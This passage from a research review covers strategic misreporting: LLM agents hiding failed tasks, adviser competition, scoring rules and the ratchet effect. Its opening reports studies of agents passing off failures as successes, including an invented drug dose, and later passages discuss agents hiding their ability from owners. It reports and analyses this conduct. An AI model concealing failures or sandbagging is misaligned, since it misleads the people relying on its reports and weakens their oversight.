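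These agents were not simply overconfident. In one case, an agent logged that it had found no dose for a drug, then gave a specific dose in its answer. This doesn't show that the agent intended to deceive anyone, since Guo and colleagues define deception as any final report that makes a failed task look successful, whatever the reason. They suggest that training rewards answers that look helpful and complete, and that agents treat a tool's error message as a minor obstacle. Concealment may therefore be a habit rather than a mistake about ability or a calculated lie.

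The form of a request affects how often agents conceal failures. Many tasks required the answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, the share of concealed failures fell from 88–95 per cent to 48–73 per cent. In a separate test with the same three models, telling the agents not to guess and to report anything unusual reduced the share from 64–83 per cent to 25–50 per cent.

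When agents hide their failures, their records become a less reliable basis for reputation. In the opening section, able agents succeeded with probability 0.8 and weak ones with probability 0.4, so each success doubled the odds that an agent was able. Suppose both kinds report 60 per cent of their failures as successes. An able agent then reports success with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92, and a weak one with probability 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.76. Each reported success multiplies the odds by only 0.92/0.76 = 1.21, so a client needs almost four reported successes to learn as much as it would from one verified success.

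A client that takes agents' reports at face value may prefer the wrong agent. If an honest agent has a competence of 0.8 and a concealing one has a competence of 0.6, their records will show success rates of 0.80 and 0.84. The penalties in referral networks would have the same problem, because they are based on comparing an expert's claims with its observed results, and would punish the honest agent for admitting its failures.

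The 60 per cent rate in this example is only illustrative. Guo and colleagues studied tasks that were impossible to complete as asked, where the agent received clear signs of trouble. In ordinary work, some failures come from mistakes the agent never notices, and it will report those as successes too.

### Profiles measured from outside

A client could avoid some of these problems by using information that doesn't come from the agent. *Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes profiles based on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers to the same question and vote for the better one. Gu groups the questions by meaning into 30 types. A model's score for each type is the share of its comparisons on those questions that it won.

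The system identifies the type of each new request and shows it to the user, who can correct it. It then picks the model with the highest win rate for that type. If people often declared ties on such questions, it treats the request as risky and takes precautions, such as asking the user a clarifying question or having a second model check the answer. It explains its choice to the user and keeps a log in case something goes wrong.

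Neither the model nor its developer can raise these scores by rewriting a description. But the scores measure something slightly different from competence, because people vote for the answer they prefer, which may not be the correct one. The win rate also depends on which other models were in the comparisons, so a model compared mostly with weak ones will look better than it is.

Ties are even harder to interpret. Suppose two models answer simple spelling questions perfectly, and people declare most of the comparisons a tie. Both models then have low win rates, so the system treats spelling as risky. Gu accepts that the tie rate reflects disagreement or ambiguity and isn't a true measure of difficulty.

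Gu found that adding the question types improved predictions of which model would win a comparison and of how difficult a question was. The predictions of the winner also used the text of the two answers, which a user doesn't have when deciding which model to ask. Gu didn't test whether people who see the profiles delegate better.

A profile can replace an agent's claim about its average competence, but it can't show which particular tasks the agent will fail. In the Confidence Game, for example, an able agent succeeds at 71 per cent of tasks. A user who knows only this figure delegates everything and gains 0.71 − 0.10 − 0.50 = 0.11 per task, compared with doing the work herself. If the agent honestly told her which tasks were hard, she would gain 0.20. The weak agent succeeds at only 29 per cent of tasks, so a user who saw only its profile would delegate nothing to it. That would protect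 her from its bluffs, but she would miss a gain of 0.05 per task from the few tasks it finds easy.

A client could combine the two sources by using the profile to judge the agent's average performance and the agent's own confidence to rank individual tasks, since most of the models Barkan and colleagues tested could rank tasks better than chance. This would work less well if the agent were paid for being chosen, because it might then report high confidence on every task.

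Profiles also go out of date. An A2A card includes a version number, and a score that people gave to one version may not apply to the next. A new agent has no score. Chatbot Arena mostly measures how well a model answers a single question, so its scores may be of little use in predicting how well an agent uses several tools in a row.

Faghih and colleagues suggest that many agents contribute to a record of how a tool has behaved in actual use. A trusted third party could combine their reports, or the agents could do it through an agreed procedure. The record would cover new versions and long tasks, but someone would have to stop providers from setting up their own agents to report successes. Contributors would also have to check the work they received, or they would record every concealed failure as a success.

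## Advisers competing for one client: theory and seven studies

Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, studied two advisers who see the same evidence and compete for one client. The client hears both advisers and learns every outcome. An adviser still gains influence by telling the truth when the client follows that adviser and lying when the client follows the rival. In most of the experiments, people who played the client came to prefer an adviser who did this to an honest one.

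In this game, advisers signal competence through the confidence they attach to their forecasts. The two advisers are equally competent, so every gain in influence comes from how they present the same information.

### How the client reweights her advisers

In each round, the client bets on black or white. She first picks an adviser to follow. Both advisers then learn the probability that black will win, and each tells her a probability, which may differ from the true one. She bets on the colour her chosen adviser favours and sees which colour wins. The advisers care only about how often she picks them.

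The client gives each adviser a weight, which is its reputation with her. The two weights, w₁ and w₂, add up to 1. After each outcome she notes c, the probability that each adviser gave to the colour that won. The first adviser's new weight is

w₁c₁² / (w₁c₁² + w₂c₂²)

In the next round she follows the adviser with the higher weight.

Suppose the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8 and gives black a 5/9 chance, while the ignored adviser has a weight of 0.2 and says white is certain to win. If white wins, the favoured adviser gave it a probability of 4/9 and the ignored adviser gave it 1. The favoured adviser's new weight is (0.8 × (4/9)²) / (0.8 × (4/9)² + 0.2 × 1²) = 0.158/0.358, or about 0.44, so it loses the client after one cautious forecast that turned out wrong.

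Squaring rewards bold claims. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an adviser who says so always scores 0.5² = 0.25. One who claims to be certain scores 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.5.

### Why the ignored adviser contradicts

In this example, the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.8 and the ignored one 0.2, and only one round remains in which advice can affect whom the client picks. Kurvers and colleagues let the advisers choose among ten probabilities of black, from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/9. They then remove every option that is never better than some other option, which leaves each adviser with two. The favoured adviser can lean slightly towards white (4/9) or black (5/9), and the ignored one can claim to be certain of white (0) or black (1). The table shows how likely the favoured adviser is to keep the client.

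| Favoured adviser's forecast for black | Rival is certain of white | Rival is certain of black |
|---|---|---|
| 4/9 | 1 | The chance that white wins |
| 5/9 | The chance that black wins | 1 |

The favoured adviser is safe if it leans the same way as its rival, because even a slight lean in the right direction leaves it with a weight of 0.55. The ignored adviser can therefore win only by disagreeing and being right. Because the favoured adviser wants to match its rival and the ignored one wants to differ, both must be unpredictable in equilibrium.

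If black has a 0.4 chance, the favoured adviser reports a 4/9 chance of black with probability 0.6 and a 5/9 chance with probability 0.4. With probability 0.6, the ignored adviser claims to be certain of black, the less likely colour, because its rival usually leans towards white. This gives it a 0.24 chance of winning the client. If it honestly reported 4/9, it would have no chance, because neither outcome would shift enough weight.

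In that round the ignored adviser has nothing to lose, because a wrong claim just leaves it ignored. Earlier in the game it has a little to lose, because being certain and wrong cuts its weight to zero, and under this rule the weight never recovers. But an adviser with a weight of 0.2 has only about a one in six chance of winning the client in the last round, so it has much less to lose than its rival, whose chance is about five in six. In the round before the last, with the same evidence, the ignored adviser still does best to claim certainty every time.

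An adviser that knows its rival is honest can do even better by telling the truth once the client has picked it. The two then give identical advice, so the weights stop changing and the chosen adviser keeps the client permanently.

The strategic adviser's best lie before that depends on how far behind it is. Suppose black has a chance of 1/3 and the honest rival says so. With a weight of 0.4, the strategic adviser is close enough to overstate its confidence in white. It can put black at 1/9 or less, and it takes the client if white wins, which happens two times in three. With a weight of 0.2, it is so far behind that exaggerating doesn't close the gap even if white wins, so it has to contradict its rival by putting black's chance above 2/3 and hope that black wins, which happens one time in three.

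Kurvers and colleagues found similar results when the client picked each adviser with a probability equal to its weight instead of always following the one with the higher weight. An adviser far behind still misreported weak evidence, and two advisers with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both stayed close to the truth.

### Misreporting to gain weight

The idea that experts might shade their forecasts to gain influence is much older. In *Optimal Reporting of Predictions*, Bayarri and DeGroot (1989) considered experts who report probabilities to a decision maker. She gives each expert a weight and updates it after seeing the outcome. They found that an expert who wants a high weight should often report something other than their honest forecast.

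Suppose she updates the weights by Bayes' rule, using the probability each expert gave to the actual outcome. An expert believes the chance of rain is 0.8, and its only rival reports 0.5. The next table shows the report that gives the expert the highest weight on average.

| Expert's current weight | Best report |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 | 0.71 |

With a weight of 0.2, an expert who claims certainty raises its expected new weight from 0.25 to 0.27. With a weight of 0.8, the same claim would lower it from 0.81 to 0.71, because the expert has little to gain and much to lose. The higher-weighted expert does better by moving its advice closer to its rival's, so that no outcome changes their weights much. This is understating, but the aim is to protect a lead, not to hide ability from an employer.

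Bayarri and DeGroot also identified the only goals for which honesty is always best. One is to maximise the logarithm of the ratio between the expert's own weight and everyone else's. The expert's report then affects this quantity only through the logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, and an honest forecast maximises the average of that logarithm.

Few experts have such a goal, but a client can change the updating rule instead. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, studied rules that reduce an expert's weight in proportion to its error. If the error is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, an expert does best to report 0 or 1, whichever is nearer to its belief. In their example, one expert thinks an event has a 0.49 chance and another is certain it will happen. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so the client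 sees a tie, although the two beliefs together clearly favour the event. If the error is squared, an expert does best to report its true belief, as it does under the quadratic scoring rule.

Sometimes the client cares about the plain distance between forecast and outcome. With honest experts, a standard rule that picks one outcome each time has at most about twice the total error of the best expert in the long run. With selfish experts, the same rule can have at least four times the best expert's error. Roughgarden and Schrijvers found an honest-reporting rule whose error is at most 3.41 times the best expert's, and proved that no such rule can guarantee a factor of two. *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning* (2020) later presented other rules that keep experts honest and whose average performance approaches that of the best expert. For experts who plan several rounds ahead,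 it had only a partial solution, which worked well in simulations.

Scoring by squared error would still leave Kurvers and colleagues' advisers with a reason to lie. Roughgarden and Schrijvers assume that an expert wants the highest weight on average, but an adviser competing for one client wants to be ahead. Suppose the client multiplies each weight by 1 − 0.4 × the squared error, and the favoured adviser has a weight of 0.53 and the ignored one 0.47. Black has a 0.4 chance of winning, and the favoured adviser reports this truthfully. If the ignored adviser does the same, they stay behind whatever happens. If they claim to be certain of black and black wins, the favoured adviser's weight falls to 0.53 × 0.856 = 0.45 while theirs stays at 0.47. The lie lowers their average weight but gives them a 40 per cent chance of taking the client.

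### An honest adviser against a strategic one

Kurvers and colleagues tested the strategy on people. Participants played the client for 20 rounds, and a program controlled two cartoon advisers. In each round, both advisers saw the same 75 balls from a rack of 100 black and white ones. Each adviser named a colour and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The client then won or lost according to the colour of one ball drawn from the rack.

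The honest adviser named the majority colour, with a confidence that matched the evidence apart from a little noise. The strategic adviser did the same when the client had picked it. If the client had not picked it and no more than 75 per cent of the balls were of one colour, it named the minority colour with a confidence of 2, 3 or 4. This made it milder than the adviser in the theory, and it never contradicted strong evidence.

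In the paper's summary, the researchers report seven preregistered studies with 802 participants, but according to the methods section they preregistered only six. The seventh was a pilot, and its 28 participants are not included in the 802.

Five of the 20 rounds were easy, with 90 balls of one colour. The first experiment, with 160 people, varied the mix in the other 15 rounds and paid clients 10 cents for every win. The second, with 140 people, repeated this but paid a flat fee. The table shows how much the odds of picking the strategic adviser rose with each round, calculated from estimates by Kurvers and colleagues.

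| Balls of one colour in the harder rounds | Paid for each win | Flat fee |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 4% |
| 60 | 3% | 3% |
| 70 | 6% | 0% |
| 80 | 3% | −1% |

The strategic adviser gained most when the evidence was weakest, as the researchers had predicted. With 50 balls of each colour, a lie turns out to be right half the time, as often as the truth. With 70 of one colour, a lie is right only about three times in ten. With 80, the strategic adviser rarely had a chance to lie, and neither group showed a clear preference. The flat-fee group showed no clear preference with 70 either.

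The third experiment repeated the most favourable condition, an even mix and payment for wins, with 45 new people. The odds rose by only 1 per cent a round, too little to distinguish from no effect. Later experiments with individuals in the same condition again found increases of about 9 and 10 per cent. The effect therefore seems real, but its size is uncertain.

The remaining experiments tested whether groups would be harder to sway. All of them used the even mix.

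| Who picked the adviser | In the laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| People playing alone | 9% | 10% |
| Each voter in a group | 3% | 6% |
| The group, by majority vote | 6% | 10% |
| Pairs who discussed each choice | 5% | Not tested |

Voters in groups favoured the strategic adviser less than people deciding alone did, but majority voting amplified their preference, so groups were about as easy to sway as individuals. For example, if each of five people independently votes for an adviser with probability 0.6, the majority picks that adviser with probability 0.68. Talking face to face didn't protect the 50 pairs either, although discussion helps people with many other problems.

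None of these clients lost money by preferring the strategic adviser, because both advisers told the truth when picked and clients won equally often on average however they chose. The experiments show how an adviser can take influence from an equally good rival, but they don't measure what clients would lose if the adviser they preferred were less competent or went on lying.

### What made clients switch

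People often stay with a choice after a win and leave it after a loss. Kurvers and colleagues found that, after a loss, clients' decisions to switch advisers also depended heavily on what the ignored adviser had said. For individuals with an even mix of balls, the odds of switching were compared with those after a win on which both advisers agreed. The odds were roughly twice as high after a loss on which the advisers agreed, and almost seven times as high after a loss on which they disagreed.

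Suppose a client switches one time in eight after a win on which the advisers agreed. The estimates then imply these chances of switching.

| | Bet won | Bet lost |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored adviser agreed | 13% | 23% |
| Ignored adviser disagreed | 14% | 49% |

The ignored adviser loses almost nothing by contradicting the other and being wrong, but gains a lot by being right. While the client follows the honest adviser, the strategic one always disagrees (bottom row), and if half of her bets win, she switches advisers in about 32 per cent of rounds. While she follows the strategic adviser, the honest one agrees with it (top row), and she switches in only 18 per cent. In the long run she therefore spends 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.18) = 64 per cent of her time with the strategic adviser.

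The same difference explains why, in every study, more of the participants who never tried the second adviser had stayed with the strategic adviser than with the honest one. A client who happens to start with the strategic adviser never hears a serious disagreement, so she has less reason to try the other. The researchers had planned to exclude participants who never tried the second adviser from the first two experiments but decided to keep them. That decision is reasonable for the same reason, although it looks like a choice that favours their result.

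Voters who had been outvoted were most likely to change sides when the group won and their preferred adviser had disagreed, so they too moved towards the adviser who had just been right.

### How people behave as advisers

The strategic adviser in these experiments was a program. An earlier study, *Neural computations underpinning the strategic management of influence in advice giving* (Hertz, Palminteri and colleagues, 2017), put people in that role. About 120 participants, some of them in a brain scanner, saw a grid of black and white squares for half a second. The mix of squares showed how likely a coin was to be in a black urn rather than a white one. Participants then advised a client, who could follow either them or a rival adviser. A computer controlled both the client and the rival, and the client updated her weights by a rule much like the one above.

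The researchers compared two predictions. Bayarri and DeGroot's analysis suggests that advisers should exaggerate when the client ignores them and hedge when the client chooses them. Theories of social rank suggest the opposite, that people who feel inferior become cautious to avoid rejection.

On average, participants claimed more confidence than the evidence justified, and they exaggerated more when the client ignored them. This supports the first prediction, but the difference was small compared with their general overconfidence, and on average they didn't hedge even when chosen. About a third were instead more confident when chosen. This was somewhat more common among people who scored high on a questionnaire about fear of being judged, though the score explained only about 6 per cent of the variation.

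Participants exaggerated most when they had recently done better than the rival but the client still ignored them. Sixteen groups of three people, each with one client and two advisers, showed the same pattern. Sincere frustration could explain this pattern as well as deliberate strategy could. In the laboratory and scanner studies, participants earned the same whether or not the client chose them.

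These advisers mostly overstated their confidence in the colour they believed in, while the strategic program named the other colour. Kurvers and colleagues suggest that people may avoid blatant lies because they care about honesty, their self-image or their reputation outside the game. Their experiments show that contradicting works on clients, but give no evidence that advisers commonly do it.

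### Overconfidence that costs advisers work

Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, found that advisers exaggerated their confidence even when clients punished exaggeration instead of rewarding it. He had 216 people make ten predictions about share prices and state their confidence in each. Half were advisers, who earned a raffle ticket for a $50 prize whenever a client hired them. The others made the same predictions in private.

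The client was a program based on the choices of 101 real people, and the adviser had no rival. In the first round, the client was more likely to hire a more confident adviser. In later rounds, confidence made no difference if the adviser's last prediction had been right. If it had been wrong, each extra percentage point of confidence lowered the odds of being hired by 5 per cent, so an adviser who had claimed 82 per cent confidence had about half the odds of one who had claimed 68 per cent.

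Participants were 81 per cent confident on average and right 53 per cent of the time. Advisers were more overconfident than the private group, and still were in the tenth round. The private group lowered their confidence after a mistake and advisers did not, but this difference could be due to chance.

Advisers may have had too little opportunity to learn, because they had only ten rounds and the client's decisions were noisy, as real clients' decisions are. Van Zant looked separately at advisers whose own experience had shown a strong link between overconfidence and losing work. Advisers who had seen fairly strong links still exaggerated, but only 16 had seen the strongest links, too few to tell whether they did too.

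The audience also accounts for only a small part of the overconfidence. Confidence exceeded accuracy by 28 percentage points, but advisers claimed only about 3 points more confidence than the private group.

In a second study, 362 people first advised a client and then made the same predictions privately, with a payment that rewarded them for reporting their confidence honestly. Some stated the chance "that I can accurately tell you" where the price would go, and others stated the chance that the price would go there. People who used the first wording, which draws attention to the speaker's skill, were more overconfident in public than in private, but those who used the second showed no clear difference. Van Zant concludes that advisers exaggerate deliberately to look competent and don't believe the exaggeration.

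Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2019), in *Strategically delusional*, concluded instead that fooling oneself can help in persuading others. Their participants took a general-knowledge test, then wrote an essay to persuade others that they had done well and estimated their own score, with a reward for accuracy. Those who wrote the essay before estimating their score gave higher estimates, although both groups had done about equally well on the test. When they could choose which answers to check, they also chose in a way that gave them better news. More confident people wrote more persuasive essays.

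Both conclusions could be right. Everyone in Van Zant's second study had already been an adviser before stating a private belief. If giving advice raised everyone's private confidence by the same amount, comparing the two wordings wouldn't reveal it. Writing an essay about one's own success may also convince the writer more than entering a percentage does. A client needs to know whether an adviser is exaggerating deliberately, because a penalty can deter that, but an adviser who sincerely believes the exaggeration needs better feedback. The same question arose about the language model in the Confidence Game, whose confidence rose when its answers became part of the game.

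### A client who considers the advisers' motives

The main limit of Kurvers and colleagues' theory is that the client follows a fixed rule. The advisers' strategies are best responses to each other and to that rule, but the client doesn't respond optimally to them. A client who knew that both advisers had the same evidence would have no reason to switch advisers. She would take a disagreement as a sign that one of them was lying, and might suspect the one with more to gain.

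The client couldn't always prove which adviser was strategic. The two disagree when she follows the honest adviser and agree when she follows the strategic one, but she would see the same pattern if the honest adviser lied whenever she followed it. With 60 balls of one colour, she could tell them apart by recording how often each adviser was right when she ignored it, because the strategic one would be right only about 40 per cent of the time. With an even mix, both would be right half the time, so she couldn't tell them apart from any record of results.

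There is some evidence that the fixed rule describes people. In Hertz and colleagues' groups of three, the human clients chose the first adviser about as often as the computer's rule would have. But there were only 16 human clients, and a different rule could produce a similar total. Kurvers and colleagues' participants reacted to confident contradictions as the rule suggests, though the researchers didn't test whether participants used that exact formula.

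In a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, evaluators also found it hard to work out forecasters' strategies and gave too much credit for being right. This mistake made honesty more attractive, because evaluators took an accurate forecast as a sign of a truthful one. Many forecasters also told the truth when a lie would have paid better. With two competing advisers, the same tendency to reward accuracy can favour the liar, because the ignored adviser only needs to be right when its rival is wrong, even if it isn't right more often overall.

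Kurvers and colleagues suspect that advisers would stray even further from the truth if there were more than two of them, since each would have more rivals to stand out from. They haven't tested this, and in a larger group, an adviser who contradicts all the others might also look suspicious.

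## Workers who hide their ability so that targets do not rise

Advisers who compete for a client have reason to overstate their certainty, but a worker with a single employer may have reason to hide her ability. If the employer learns how much she can do, it may raise her target or cut her rate of pay, so she holds back. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010), in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, quote a 1931 account from a large American tyre factory. Workers on piece rates had raised their earnings to $12 a day, and management immediately cut the rate. From then on, the workers assumed the factory would pay at most $7 a day and were careful to produce no more than they needed to earn that, although they could have produced more.

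### When holding back pays

Charness and colleagues built an experiment around a food stand on a campus. An owner rents the stand to a worker, who keeps the revenue. She can sell 50 or 100 a week. Selling 50 costs an able worker 12.5 in effort, and selling 100 costs her 50. For a weak worker, the costs are 25 and 100. The owner charges 15 for the first week and sees how much she sells, but not whether she is able. He then sets the rent for the next two weeks at 15 or 33 a week.

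In the first week, an able worker gains 100 − 50 − 15 = 35 by working fully and 50 − 12.5 − 15 = 22.5 by holding back. If the owner takes high sales as proof of ability, the worker's choice also affects the rent. In the last two weeks she has no more reason to hide her ability, so she works fully whichever she chose.

| First week | Rent afterwards | Gain in the first week | Gain in the next two weeks | Total |
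|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works fully | 33 a week | 35 | 34 | 69 |
| Holds back | 15 a week | 22.5 | 70 | 92.5 |

By holding back, she loses 12.5 now and gains 36 later. If she values later gains at δ times their amount, holding back is worthwhile when 36δ is more than 12.5, which means δ is above 0.35. A worker with a δ of 0.2 therefore works fully, and one with a δ of 0.9 holds back. A longer second period has the same effect as more patience. If that period lasted only one week, holding back would bring 18 instead of 36, and δ would have to be above 0.69.

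The owner may suspect that some workers with low sales are able, but it doesn't pay him to raise their rent. A weak worker makes only 25 a week before rent, so she leaves if he charges 33. If a third of workers are able and all of them hold back, the high rent brings him 66 from one worker in three, an average of 22 per worker. The low rent brings him 30 from each worker. He would raise the rent only if he thought the probability that a worker was able was above 30/66, or about 0.45.

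Each side is then playing a best response to the other, so this is an equilibrium. Honest behavior, in which every able worker works fully, is not an equilibrium, because the owner would take low sales as proof of weakness and any patient able worker could gain by holding back.

Hiding is harder when most workers are able. Suppose 60 per cent are able, and they value both periods equally. If all the able workers held back, the owner would raise everyone's rent. In equilibrium, 56 per cent of them hold back, which leaves the owner undecided about raising the rent of workers with low sales, and he keeps it low for 35 per cent of those workers. The strategic agent in the Confidence Game likewise bluffed just often enough to leave the user undecided.

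### The price of early honesty

The owner could offer a bonus for high sales in the first week. An able worker with a δ of 1 would need a bonus of at least 36 − 12.5 = 23.5, about two-thirds of the extra rent the owner could then collect from her.

The bonus can fail in a longer relationship. If the second period lasts five weeks, the able worker needs a bonus of 5 × 18 − 12.5 = 77.5. A weak worker who sells 100 to get that bonus makes 77.5 − 15 = 62.5 in the first week, and can leave when the rent goes up. If she sold 50 and stayed, she would make only 60 over all six weeks. So she copies the able worker, and high sales no longer prove ability.

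*Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies the problem in a planned economy. A central planner pays a firm a bonus for each unit it produces, observes its output and then sets new terms. The firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner doesn't. A productive firm can hide its ability by producing as little as an unproductive one. It loses something now but gains easier terms later. The firm hides if the loss is small, reveals its productivity if the loss is large enough, and in between sometimes hides and sometimes doesn't.

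The planner can make hiding more expensive by raising the first-period bonus, because a firm that holds back output then gives up more money. In the paper's example, doubling the bonus makes hiding four times as expensive. But a higher bonus also leaves the productive firm with more profit and can lead it to produce output that costs more than it is worth. Where a higher bonus does make hiding more expensive, the best first-period bonus is at least as high as it would be if the two sides met only once. In some cases, the planner does better to offer first-period terms that only a productive firm would accept, even though an unproductive firm would be worth keeping if there were only one period.

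In *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (1985), Laffont and Tirole model a regulator who pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The firm's ability can lie anywhere within a range, and the regulator sees the project's cost but not how much effort the firm put into reducing it. They prove that no first-period payment scheme can make firms of every ability reveal how able they are.

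The food stand illustrates the argument if workers can now sell any amount and the owner can charge any rent. Suppose one worker does best by selling 100, which leaves her 50 before rent, and a slightly weaker one by selling 99, which leaves her 49.5. An owner who knew their abilities would charge each of them that full amount. If the first worker sells 99, she loses only 0.005 that week, because a small change near her best output hardly affects what she has left. But the owner mistakes her for the weaker worker and charges 49.5, so she keeps 0.5 in every later week.

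To stop her, the owner would have to pay at least 0.495 extra for sales of 100, even if only one more week remained. The weaker worker could then sell 100 too, also at a cost of about 0.005, collect the extra payment and quit. She would lose nothing by quitting, since an owner who knew her ability would leave her with nothing anyway. Any payment that keeps the stronger worker honest therefore tempts the weaker one to imitate her.

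Firms of different ability therefore end up producing at the same cost. In the simplest equilibria, they form groups in which every firm has the same cost, much like the intervals in Crawford and Sobel's theory of cheap talk. When the range of abilities is narrow, the regulator's best scheme makes firms from almost the whole range behave alike.

Firms don't always slack on average when the regulator doesn't know their ability. In one case that Laffont and Tirole work out, the regulator sets a single demanding cost target to limit how much the efficient firms can slack. The least efficient firms then work harder than they would if the regulator knew their ability.

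A longer relationship doesn't necessarily reveal a worker's ability. *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, by Gerardi and Maestri, models a firm and a worker who can deal with each other indefinitely. If both are extremely patient and the worker is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers the same contract whatever the worker's ability.

### A promise not to use what one learns

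The problem disappears if the employer can commit to future terms. Laffont and Tirole show that a regulator that can do this does best by offering the same scheme in both periods, in effect promising to ignore what it learns in the first.

If the owner of the food stand promises to keep the rent at 15 a week, an able worker works at full ability from the start and makes 35 + 70 = 105 instead of 92.5. The owner still collects 45. He could also charge her 5 more in the first week if she sells 100, and both would be better off than when she hides her ability. Unlike the bonus, the promise works however long the relationship lasts.

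Freixas and colleagues point out that being able to commit never leaves a planner worse off, because it could always promise to do what it would have done anyway. But the promise has to be believable, and once the worker has sold 100, the owner can gain 36 by breaking it. A new planner may also ignore the last one's promises, and a long-term plan is hard to write, especially if it has to cover everything the planner might learn later.

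An employer can also cut pay without technically breaking a promise not to. *Testing for the Ratchet Effect* (Cardella and Depew, 2016) lists several ways, such as reclassifying the job or giving it to new workers at a lower rate.

### What happens when workers or employers have rivals

Charness and colleagues tested the food-stand game on 159 people in France, mostly engineering and business students. Participants played the owners and able workers, and a computer played the weak workers, who made up two-thirds of all workers. After five practice rounds that covered only the first week, participants played 20 rounds of the full game, with new partners each round.

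In the first version, each owner dealt with one worker. In the second, two owners made offers to each worker, and only the owner she had rented from knew her earlier sales. In the third, each owner could choose between two workers.

| | One owner, one worker | Two owners per worker | Two workers per owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Able workers' first-week choices to hold back | 61% | 0% | 12% |
| Rent increases after high sales | 92% | 30% | 94% |
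| Able workers' average earnings per round | 80 | 104 | 44 |
| Owners' average earnings per round | 47 | 23 | 51 |

With one owner and one worker, able workers worked fully in 93 per cent of the practice rounds, so they knew what paid best when the future didn't matter. In the full game, nine of the 14 held back almost every time after the first few rounds, while four never did. Given how often owners raised the rent, holding back was the better choice: it was worth about 88 per round, compared with 72 for working fully.

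When each worker could choose between two owners, able workers worked fully all 180 times. Their current owner still raised the rent in 30 per cent of cases, but they could usually move to the other owner, and they always did so when only the current owner had raised the rent.

With two workers per owner, hiding almost disappeared for a different reason. An owner who saw low sales could offer the stand to the other worker, so an able worker who held back might lose the stand before benefiting from the low rent. Owners switched workers in 37 per cent of the cases where sales were low. The able workers were honest but did badly, because owners nearly always raised the rent after high sales and there weren't enough stands for everyone.

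The experiment kept the same two rents in every version, although real competition would probably change them too. The game was also simple, which may have helped people see the benefit of hiding their ability. In an earlier experiment by Ananish Chaudhuri, most of the able participants revealed their ability, and their partners often failed to take advantage of it. Charness and colleagues suspect that Chaudhuri's game was too complicated.

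### Holding back at a real task

The able workers at the food stand only chose a number on a screen, but Cardella and Depew had people stuff envelopes for a university alumni association in Texas. Participants worked for two ten-minute periods and earned 20 cents per envelope in the first.

One group knew that the rate would stay at 20 cents per envelope, so its output shows how much people could do with no reason to hold back. In a second group, anyone who completed more than 29 envelopes in the first period would earn only 10 cents per envelope in the second. Someone able to complete 40 envelopes in the first period and 45 in the second would make $12.50 by working fully in both, but $14.80 by stopping at 29 in the first and working fully in the second.

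In two other groups, the rate fell for all seven people in a session if at least four of them went over 29. People in one of these groups could talk for three minutes before starting.

| Condition | Average output in the first period | Share who completed 29 or fewer |
|---|---|---|
| Rate stays the same | 34.6 | 24% |
| Cut depends on own output | 29.4 | 71% |
| Cut depends on the group | 33.5 | 29% |
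| Cut depends on the group, with discussion | 31.7 | 53% |

When a rate cut depended on their own output, 36 per cent of people stopped at exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2 per cent when the rate was fixed. When the cut depended on the group's output, each person could work fully and hope the others would hold back, and output was not clearly lower than with a fixed rate. A short conversation restored much of the restraint, although nobody could see afterwards who had kept to an agreement.

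Holding back also made people less productive later. In the second period, those who had faced an individual cut averaged 39.8 envelopes, compared with 44.6 for those on a fixed rate. Lower pay explains little of this gap, because another group that worked freely in the first period and then earned only 10 cents per envelope still averaged 43.6. Cardella and Depew conclude that the lost practice reduced output by at least 9 per cent, so an agent that hides its competence for long enough may end up less competent.

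Participants knew the exact limit and what would happen if they passed it, so the experiment shows that people hold back when they expect a cut, but not how well they predict an employer's reaction. Evidence from real workplaces is harder to get because researchers rarely know how much workers could have produced. Cardella and Depew describe a field experiment by Bellemare and Shearer at a tree-planting firm, where workers planted less during a trial period if low output could earn them a higher rate later. But Allen and Lueck found little sign of the ratchet effect in a study of farm contracts.

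### Rival bidders and exposure

An agent loses most by revealing its ability when no one else is bidding for its services and its employer can change the terms. In the version with one owner and one worker, high sales raised the chance of a rent increase from 12 to 92 per cent, and an able worker lost 29 on average as a result. With two owners, both charged her the high rent in only 6 of 180 cases, so the average loss was 1.2.

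A rival employer can therefore substitute for a binding promise. Roland and Sekkat make this argument about state-owned firms in *Market Socialism and the Managerial Labour Market*. When the government is the only employer of managers, it can't credibly promise not to change their terms. If a private sector would also hire them, the promise becomes credible, because they can leave if the government breaks it. The managers then also have a reason to build a reputation for ability, as in Holmström's model.

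The protection may be weaker if every bidder knows how able the worker is. In the experiment, the second owner hadn't seen her sales and kept his rent low because she was probably weak. If both owners were sure that she was able, each could expect 33 from matching the other's high rent and 30 from undercutting it, so high rents from both would also be an equilibrium. This depends on there being only two possible rents. If owners could set rents in between, one could undercut the other slightly and be certain to win her.

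In the opening example, agent A lost money because its owner learned of its ability and sent it harder queries at the old fee. A would have had no reason to hide its ability if another owner had offered it the ordinary mix of queries at that fee, or if its own owner had fixed the mix in advance. AgentSociety's cap on what a neighbour may report would protect an able agent in a similar way if the ledger could enforce it. An agent whose skill is useful to only one client has no rival bidder, so it has to rely on such a rule or hide its ability.

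## Neighbours who rank one another: a field experiment in India

An able worker can hide her ability more easily from an owner who sees only her weekly sales than from her neighbours. In *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs Using Community Information*, Hussam, Rigol and Roth (2022) asked owners of very small businesses in the Indian city of Amravati to rank one another. Lenders there have little reliable information, since few such businesses have records to judge them by, and nobody penalises false claims as colleagues do in a referral network. The neighbours knew who would make good use of money, but their rankings became less accurate once they could affect who received it.

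### How well the neighbours predicted

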